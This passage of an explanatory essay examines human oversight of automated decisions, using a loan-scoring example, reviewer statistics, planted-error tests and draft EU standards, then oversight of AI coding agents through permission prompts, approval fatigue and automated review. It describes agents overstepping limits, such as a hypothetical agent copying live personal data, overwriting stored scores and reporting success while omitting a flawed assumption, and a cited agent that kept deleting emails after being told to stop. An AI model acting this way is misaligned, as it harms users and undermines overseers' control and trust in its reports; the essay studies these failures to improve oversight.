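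The errors that remain in a stricter system may also be harder for people to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial face recognition systems would have matched. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lowest of three security settings and 21% of those from the highest, where the systems make far fewer false matches. They also confirmed only 67% of the true matches.

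At those last two rates, review would reduce total errors only if more than about 29% of the matches were wrong. That figure is probably too pessimistic for real reviewers, because the researchers chose difficult true matches, and nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have encouraged answers of "different". A false match can also do far more harm than an unnecessary second check, for instance if it leads to an arrest.

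Reviewers can change their results without getting any better at spotting mistakes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard measure of the ability to tell them apart:

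sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct decisions overturned)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 3% becomes about −1.9. The officers' sensitivity is 1.6. With almost the same sensitivity, they could produce any of these results:

| When officers overturn a decision | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Sensitivity | Wrong decisions left |
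|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when almost certain | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6 | About 47 |
| When fairly confident | 40% | 3% | 1.6 | 58.5 |
| Whenever in doubt | 60% | 8% | 1.7 | 96 |

The lender could therefore cut wrong decisions from 58.5 to about 47 just by asking officers for firmer evidence before they overturn a decision. But the officers would then miss 40 of the system's 50 errors instead of 30, and an applicant with a false credit record would be less likely to have a wrong decision corrected.

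### Which cases should they see?

| Cases reviewed | What speaks for it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| All | No decision takes effect unseen | Officers spend seconds on each file and confirm nearly everything |
| A random sample | Gives a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong | The same kind of error keeps reaching applicants outside the sample |
| Cases that raise an alert | Officers spend their time where errors are likely | Successful complaints come mostly from cases without an alert |
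| A later audit | Officers have time to look for patterns | Each audit finds the errors that the last one found |

Sending reviewers only selected cases can turn a harmful review into a useful one. Suppose the lender sends the officers only the 200 applications that are closest to the cut-off or contain conflicting records, and these include 30 of the day's 50 errors. The error rate among them is 15%, well above the 7% needed for the officers to remove more errors than they add. If they perform as before, they remove 12 errors and add 5.1, which leaves 43.1 wrong decisions that day. But they may perform worse, because borderline applications are harder to judge.

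The lender also has to decide whether that improvement is worth the money. A rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the loss from accepting an output with the cost of checking it. Review pays if

q < 1 − r − c/L

where q is the chance that the output is correct, r the chance that it is wrong after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. For the 200 selected applications, q is 85% and r is 11.55%, so c/L has to be below 3.45%. If a review costs 5 euros, preventing an error must be worth at least 145 euros. The answer may depend on whether L includes only the lender's lost profit or also the harm to the applicant.

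Officers who review only alerts will miss any error that doesn't raise one, however careful they are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in an American food assistance programme. In the scenario where the AI detected a smaller share of the errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did when staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. A weakness of the combined method was that flagged cases were reviewed only once, so any error the reviewer failed to correct remained.

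The lender could similarly add 20 randomly chosen applications a day from the 800 that raise no alert. If 20 of each day's 800 decisions are wrong, reviewers should find about ten errors in 20 working days. This would do little for applicants outside the sample, but if the count jumped from ten errors to thirty, the lender would know that its alerts had stopped working.

Auditing decisions after they are made suits those that are easy to undo. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system beforehand, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. For example, a lender can reverse its refusal of a loan, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat they wanted to buy.

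### What should they see, and when?

The lender can show its officers the score before they open the file, after they have formed a view, or not at all. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether forming a view first helps, and explanations help mainly when reviewers can check them quickly, so the lender should test its own review screen.

The lender could hide the score in a random tenth of the selected files. Suppose officers refuse 70% of the applications below 400 points when they can't see the score, and 97% when they can. The score clearly affects their judgement, but this difference doesn't show whether it makes them more accurate, since an accurate score should change some decisions. To find out, the lender has to compare officers' decisions with and without the score on files where it knows the right answer. If officers catch far fewer errors when they can see the score,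 the lender should show it later in the review.

The organisation that designs the review screen often doesn't decide how people work with it. The AI Act requires providers to make reviewers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. For example, a provider that warns about overreliance on every page still can't stop a lender from giving its officers too many files to review.

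### How long do they have?

Four officers who each work seven hours a day have 1,680 minutes between them. If they review 1,000 decisions a day, they have 1.7 minutes for each, with no allowance for breaks or phone calls.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) sets this as a condition that the number of cases multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the time the reviewers have. If a proper review takes eight minutes, the lender needs 8,000 minutes a day, and its officers have 21% of that. It can hire 16 more officers, review fewer cases or accept shallower reviews. If the officers reviewed only the 200 selected applications, they would have 8.4 minutes for each.

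A lender that breaks the condition may not notice. Suppose the volume doubles to 2,000 decisions a day, and the rushed officers now catch 20% of errors instead of 40%. They still find 20 errors a day, so the monthly report shows no change, but the number they miss has risen from 30 to 80. The lender is more likely to see the problem in review times, or in a test with planted errors.

More time for each file also has a cost, because other applicants wait longer, as *Queue & AI* (2026) shows with a mathematical model. The effect is strong when reviewers are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, files arrive at random and the average wait is

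u / (1 − u) × average review time

where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a file arrives every 6.25 minutes on average and takes 5 minutes, the officer is busy 80% of the time and files wait 20 minutes. Half a minute more per file raises the wait to 40 minutes. An organisation should therefore leave its reviewers some idle time, which managers tend to regard as waste.

Reviewers' spare time matters even more when something goes wrong. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose measuring the total delay from a system's action to the repair, including the wait for an alert and the wait for a reviewer. They suggest treating a sudden increase in this delay as an alarm. If a faulty data feed flagged 5,000 loan applications at once, officers who together review 200 a day would need 25 working days to clear them. It would be better to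 stop the refusals and repair the feed before then.

### What may they do?

An officer who can only confirm or overturn a refusal has to guess when the file is unclear. A button that lets the officer hold the application and request a document avoids this. If officers confirm refusals and later say they had doubts, the lender can tell that the button is missing or too hard to use.

Officers should also be able to report that they disagree with a rule. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts stopping a process that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with the person whose decision it is. An officer who thinks that 60 points is too harsh a penalty for a missed payment should tell the head of lending. If each officer quietly applied a different penalty, two identical applicants could get different answers.

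The lender could require a second officer to agree before an override takes effect. If the officers saw all 1,000 decisions, this would add only 48.5 reviews a day. If the second officer were equally accurate and judged independently, the extra review would remove 8 errors and add fewer than one, leaving about 43. But officers would need a colleague's approval to disagree with the system but not to agree with it, so some would stop trying to override it. The lender could reduce this imbalance by having the second officer also check some of the confirmations.

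### What happens when they disagree?

An organisation can make an override final, let a supervisor reverse it, or require a written reason. Final overrides give officers real authority, but nobody checks the 28.5 correct decisions they overturn. Written reasons help the lender learn from disagreements. But if only overrides need a reason, officers can clear a file fastest by confirming the system's decision, so they should also give reasons for a random sample of confirmations.

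*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers have time, expertise and organisational protection. It also recommends looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes.

At the lender, protecting officers would mean that their bonuses don't depend on agreeing with the system or clearing files quickly. Officers should also find out how their overrides turned out, since they can't improve without knowing which ones were right. If supervisors reverse nearly all overrides, or the number of overrides drops sharply after one officer gets into trouble, officers have probably learned not to voice disagreement.

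### Testing with planted errors

The lender can't use ordinary work to calculate what share of errors its officers catch, because it doesn't know how many they missed. It can measure that share by planting errors and counting how many the officers catch.

Regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners check. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results the staff can't see. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for people who review alerts from AI monitoring systems.

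The lender could create 100 applications that the system wrongly refuses, for example because of another person's missed payment, and include in each file the evidence that would reveal the mistake. If the officers catch 40, the best estimate of their detection rate is 40%. Chance alone could easily produce a somewhat different count, so the 95% range is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100)

or about 30% to 50%. Narrowing this to five points either side would take about 370 planted errors. With only 25 for each of the four officers, an officer who catches ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%, which is a poor basis for deciding whom to promote.

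The test also needs to include correct decisions. If it counted only the errors caught, an officer who overturned every decision would get full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* suggests including true statements that look surprising. For the lender, these could be correct refusals of people with high incomes.

Measuring wrong overturns takes more cases, because they are rare and the break-even rate is low. If officers overturn 3% of 950 correct decisions in a test, the true rate could be from 1.9% to 4.1%. That range includes the break-even rate of 2.1%, so the lender couldn't be sure that its review does harm.

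AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that an organisation can see whether its staff notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. But officers who know they are being tested may try harder, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how many errors people catch in real life. The lender can avoid this problem by putting applications from invented applicants in the normal queue, which endangers no one. Five a day would supply 100 planted errors in 20 working days without making errors much more common than usual.

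A test can also overstate how well reviewers perform if its errors are too easy to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had created all seven by removing information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. The lender should therefore copy errors from successful complaints into its test, and include files where an important document is missing.

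A test result may not carry over to another system, even an equally accurate one. In the face recognition study, the share of false matches that volunteers accepted at the highest security setting varied almost twofold among four comparable algorithms. The lender should repeat its test whenever it changes the model or the screen, and could run it before choosing a supplier.

### Override rates and logs

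Organisations often report how many outputs their reviewers overturned, because the number is easy to collect. At the lender, officers overturn 48.5 decisions a day, or 4.85%. But officers who caught 80% of the errors and wrongly overturned 0.9% of the correct decisions would also overturn about 48.5 a day, and would leave 18.5 wrong decisions instead of 58.5.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since the system may be excellent or the officers may have stopped reading the cases. A sudden change is more informative. If overrides double in a week, something has probably changed in the model, the applicants or the officers, and someone should investigate which.

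To judge individual overrides, the lender needs records. AESIA recommends logging both what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), written for companies that develop AI, would record whether and how a person reviewed each output, how far AI assisted with the review, and any defects, including how serious they were and when somebody discovered them. For the application with 360 points, the lender should be able to reconstruct the following:

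- the versions of the model and the cut-off, and the income, years and missed payments used, with the source and date of each
- the score, the recommendation and any explanation, as they appeared on the officer's screen
- who reviewed the file, when they opened and closed it, and which documents they looked at
- the officer's own judgement before seeing the score, if the process asks for one, and the final decision with its reason
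- any later complaint, correction or reversal

Such a log might show that the officer closed the file after 26 seconds without opening the bank statement on page 4. Together with the day's workload, it might also show that the officer had no time to open the statement, which would make it harder to blame the officer for the lender's planning. But such a detailed record can also be used to monitor staff, and officers who know that somebody counts their clicks may open documents without reading them. The lender should limit who can see the log and how long it is kept. The contents list of prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, includes sections on retention, log protection and privacy.

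### What auditors may ask for

A companion draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight under the AI Act. DIN, the German standards institute, published it in August 2026, and the public enquiry ended on 7 October. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, systems that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Auditors will therefore probably use it as a checklist, although its content may still change.

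Its headings already suggest what an auditor could ask the lender.

| Topic in the draft | A question for the lender |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | If the credit bureau sends faulty data, how quickly must somebody stop the refusals, and can they? |
| Overload and conflict | What happens on a day when 400 applications need review instead of 200? |
| Testing for automation bias | How many planted errors did officers catch, and how many correct decisions did they overturn? |
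| Disregard | Can an officer decide without using the score? |
| Override | Can an officer turn a refusal into an approval? |
| Reverse | Can the lender undo a refusal after the letter has gone out? |
| Safe state transition | When somebody stops the system, do applications wait, or does it refuse them? |

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and has a section on cases where real-time human intervention isn't technically feasible. It seems to recognise that oversight doesn't always mean a person approving every decision. According to DIN's project page, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. If the lender buys its model, many of these questions will go to the supplier first.

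### Designing for distrust

An officer or an auditor may lack the skill to oversee a system, or may have reasons not to. Johann Laux therefore wants institutions to build distrust of human overseers into their design. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building in distrust, for instance through elections and independent courts. Laux derives six principles from it, mainly for public bodies, though a lender could use them too.

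*Justification* requires an organisation to explain why it uses an AI system and to show that its overseers are competent. This fits Green's demand for evidence before anyone relies on overseers. *Periodical mandates* would make the lender change its outside auditors from time to time, so that the auditors have less reason to please it in the hope of another contract. Laux accepts that rotation can reduce competence, because new auditors may know less about the system.

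*Collective decisions* spread the judgement over several people. The AI Act requires two people for certain biometric identifications, but Laux argues that pooling two judgements almost never improves accuracy, and would add a third person. In the loan example, if three officers judged all 1,000 decisions independently and the majority won, they would catch 35% of the errors and overturn fewer than 0.3% of the correct decisions, leaving about 35 wrong decisions. But each officer would have only 34 seconds per file, and officers who see the same score are unlikely to judge independently. Laux also warns that groups can amplify their members' mistakes.

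*Limited competence of institutions* means that no single body should control all of the oversight. For example, the manager who sets the officers' targets shouldn't also run the planted-error test. *Justiciability and accountability* mean that applicants can appeal or go to court. *Transparency* applies to the oversight itself, including whether humans are really involved, whether the reviewers use AI, and how they performed in tests. A lender that had to publish that its officers caught 40 of 100 planted errors would have a strong reason to improve the figure, but it might do so by planting easier errors.

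Laux expects these principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against lack of skill. Even an honest officer with an independent auditor may be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one.

### When to drop the reviewer

The lender should stop asking officers to approve individual decisions if they still overturn too many correct ones after it has selected their cases and given them enough time. It should also stop if the file contains nothing that could reveal an error, or if the decision has to take effect before anyone could read it.

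The lender might prevent more errors by spending the money for reviewers elsewhere. If half of the 50 daily errors came from credit records matched to the wrong person, a better matching procedure could prevent up to 25, compared with the 20 that officers catch. It might also avoid overturning any correct decisions. The lender could also switch to a simpler model, or stop using a model for applicants it handles badly.

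Reviewing appeals is often a better use of an officer's time than routine approval, because applicants know things that the file doesn't show. Suppose 30 applicants a day appeal and a third of them are right. If officers still caught 40% of the wrong refusals, they could overturn up to 20% of the correct ones before they made more errors than they fixed. They would probably catch more than 40%, since the applicant brings the evidence.

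The lender can't drop human oversight altogether, because the AI Act will still require somebody who can monitor the system and intervene. Appeals also aren't enough, because they help only applicants who complain. The lender should therefore have an officer check a random sample of uncontested refusals, and give the officer enough time to phone the applicants.

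## What can a human in the loop do when AI agents act?

Loan officers review one decision at a time, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The person in the loop is usually the user, who handed over the job to save time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this user has to oversee the agent while pursuing their own goal, so every careful check delays their work. The agent also acts and writes faster than anyone can follow. Some of its actions are irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup. The user often has to judge an action by the agent's own description, which may leave out something important.

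### One task, prompt by prompt

Suppose the lender's program counts payments as missed even when the lender's own bank failed to process them. A developer tells a coding agent to stop counting payments that the bank lost. The agent reads the program and then makes sixty requests for permission, including these:

1. **Change twelve lines of the scoring program.** The prompt shows the old and new lines, so the developer can compare them. The lender keeps earlier versions of the program, so a mistake would be easy to undo.
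2. **Run the tests.** The prompt shows a short command that starts a script, but not what the script does.
3. **Copy 500 applicants' records from the live database.** The agent's explanation is that the tests need examples of lost payments. That is plausible, but the developer never asked for it, and it puts personal data somewhere new.
4. **Recalculate 40,000 stored scores.** The agent describes this as keeping the records consistent. It would overwrite the scores behind past refusals, which the lender needs if an applicant complains.

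The agent then reports that lost payments no longer count and that all tests pass. It doesn't mention that the new program treats every payment without a date as lost, an assumption contained in the twelve lines the developer approved first. As a result, some people who did miss a payment will now get loans.

The third and fourth requests need thought, but they look much like the other 58. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

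For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such requests. They recommend that tools distinguish between what an agent has permission to do and what the user intended. The agent in the example may have a valid password for the live database, but the developer did not intend to involve live data. Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to rule out a whole approach. Otherwise, if the developer refuses the copy of 500 records, the agent may next ask for 50.

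### How often people approve, and what they miss

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once per session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

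This is direct evidence of *approval fatigue*, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. It has limits, though. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking one person's attention over time. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default. Even so, the prompts would be a reliable safeguard only if developers were several times more careful with their own code than these testers were.

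People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to around 9%. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, they go from acting as gates to acting as switches. Some of the change may arise because people who distrust the agent probably don't keep using it for 750 sessions.

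Stepping in works only if people notice that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the checks fail, or had a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the defects that the checks didn't reveal, while remaining highly confident. Some found evidence of a defect but misread it. The lender's developer, who has just read that all tests pass, could miss a defect in the same way.

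### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Beyond approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave the work to an agent gradually lose the attention and skill they need to judge it. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence it draws on varies a good deal.

| Claim | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
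|---|---|---|
| People accept a machine's wrong suggestions | Studies such as the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues | Experiments, but with simpler systems than agents |
| People who only watch lose track of the situation | Endsley and Kiris's 1995 study | Experiment on older automation |
| Using a language model reduces mental engagement | Brain recordings of people writing essays | Experiment, which the paper calls initial evidence |
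| Skills fade | The comparison of colonoscopies before and after doctors began using AI | Observation |
| Developers lose touch with the code and take shortcuts | Interviews with 17 developers | Self-reports |
| Supervising an agent is mind-numbing | A blog post and an anonymous Reddit post | Self-reports |

The interviews come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Passi is an author of both papers, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the interviewers. The developers described shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct. They were experienced users, so novices may well do worse. However, interviews can't show how many errors developers miss by taking these shortcuts.

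The claim about attention is well supported, especially by the newer experiments from Anthropic and from Dissanayake and colleagues. The claim that overseeing agents causes lasting loss of skill is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from studies of essay writing and colonoscopies, and from self-reports. Testing it would require following developers for months and measuring how well they find errors without an agent's help.

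Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. This is a hypothesis, but it follows from how such training works.

Their remedies are for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. The companies could present related actions together for a single review, ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and ask them at risky moments what assumption their approval rests on. The organisations could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell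 and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance.

Another proposal is that nobody should oversee an agent whose output benefits them. This makes sense in a large organisation, but it rules out the most common arrangement, in which the user both oversees the agent and benefits from its output. Most of the proposed remedies come from research on other kinds of automation. One of them, making people form their own judgement before they see the system's, has had mixed results even in that research.

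One of the three opposing views the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while following a plan with many steps, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The shift from approving to interrupting suggests that people do adapt, but nobody has shown that experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

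Another view is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that explanations can mislead and that no screen design can cure exhaustion. The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably share human values. The paper responds that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that training on human preferences is unreliable if the people giving feedback have stopped paying attention.

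### What each arrangement lets a person know and prevent

A lender that doubts its developers can read sixty prompts has several alternatives, which it can also combine.

| Arrangement | What the person can still know | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Each action as the prompt describes it, while they keep reading | Any action, before it happens |
| Approve only irreversible or costly actions | The actions that somebody classed as risky | Serious harm from one of those actions, but not harm that builds up from small ones |
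| Set limits in advance | The rules, and later the record of what happened | Whatever the rules cover, if software enforces them |
| Automated review, with a person for exceptions | The actions that the reviewing model refers to them | Those actions, but not the ones the model wrongly lets through |
| Later audit | The whole course of the task, if the records are complete | Only a repetition, though they may be able to undo some of the damage |

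Companies increasingly want AI agents to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants agents to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, and that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The mathematical model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports asking less often. If each request tires the reviewer a little, a system that makes 500 requests a day can be less safe than one that makes five. The model assumes this fatigue and doesn't measure how quickly it builds.

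Fewer actions need approval if more of them are reversible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's work, so that they don't have to catch every problem beforehand. If the lender saved a copy of its 40,000 scores, it could undo the recalculation. But a checkpoint wouldn't help if the agent had sent applicants' records to another company.

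Somebody also has to decide which actions are risky. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort agents' tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation, a rule that banned one kind of action failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A person who is shown only the risky actions therefore depends on a classification that can be wrong.

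Claude Code's "auto mode", an example of *automated review*, lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check, while a second model reviews most other actions. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something harmful. A quick filter first stops suspicious actions, along with 8.5% of harmless ones, and a slower check of the stopped actions reduces this error rate to 0.4%. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

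This process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The same mistake could allow the recalculation of the lender's scores, since the developer did ask for a change in how the program counts payments.

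Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

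*Later audit* suits the way many developers already work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they sometimes turn to another task while an agent works and review the result when it finishes. But the agent itself usually writes the summary they read, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out. Full records of an agent's actions are more trustworthy, but people in the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found them cumbersome to check. A display designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

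Other software can search the records for them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether automated monitors can find both the important choices an agent didn't point out to the user and the evidence for them. The assumption about payments without a date is one such choice. The lender could also find it without reading any records, by running a few hundred old applications through both versions of the program and looking at the decisions that changed.

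### Should people set limits instead of approving actions?

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue for setting an agent's limits in advance. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, answering routine ones and arranging meetings. If she had to approve each reply, the agent would save her little time, but if she only reviewed overall patterns once a month, it might reveal unpublished results to a journalist before she noticed. They propose that she specify beforehand which rules and values the agent must respect and when it must hand a message to her. Afterwards she would inspect what it did and revise the rules.

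The rules make the process faster and let her make the important decisions when she has time to think, rather than after dozens of prompts. They also cover actions she would never have had time to see.

But rules can fail, and Baum and colleagues divide these failures into specification, translation, compliance and inspection. At the lender, the developer might forget to mention live data, or might ban "customer data" when the agent's software doesn't treat credit scores as such. The agent might break a rule, or nobody might check the records afterwards. Compliance is safer when software separate from the agent enforces the rule. In a case Yan describes, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

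Yan's main experiment tested whether people set useful limits. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on those a model referred to them, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

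| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. We can't tell from the experiment why they approved more than the other groups did, but it does show that "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when people are inclined to say yes, so it doesn't work as a limit.

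In the second group, the reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Automated review that refers every doubtful action to a person can't protect people who then approve those actions.

Yan's findings are weaker evidence against firm limits, since participants set so few. Their 16 "never" rules automatically blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 necessary ones. Rules set before the details are known can block necessary actions, which may be why people avoid "never". Yet only 10 of 35 people banned the assistant from reading any private data, even though its tasks never required any. They may be stricter with a real bank account than with a simulated one.

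Lost awareness is harder to fix. Someone who sets rules and turns to other work knows little about the task when the agent suddenly hands over a difficult case, the problem Bainbridge described in factories. They may also feel safer than they are. Baum and colleagues discuss this *illusion of control* as an objection to their proposal. Yan's results give the objection some support, because participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, although the third group was clearly less well protected than the first.

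Limits also can't cover what nobody foresaw, such as the assumption about payments without a date. Reviewing the agent's plan might reveal it. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a tool that displays an agent's assumptions, decisions and criteria for success before work begins, then keeps the accepted plan so that developers can compare it with the result. A developer may well notice "payments without a date count as lost" in a list of six assumptions. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people take them more seriously than single actions, but it doesn't show that people find dangerous mistakes in them, because many rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted.

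The argument for limits is strongest where the answer is the same in every case. The lender can have software block the agent from the live database, so no developer has to refuse the request at the end of a long day. Whether to recalculate old scores does depend on the case, so a prompt should ask the developer to decide and include a description of the effect that doesn't come from the agent. The developer is much more likely to read that prompt if it is one of three instead of one of sixty.
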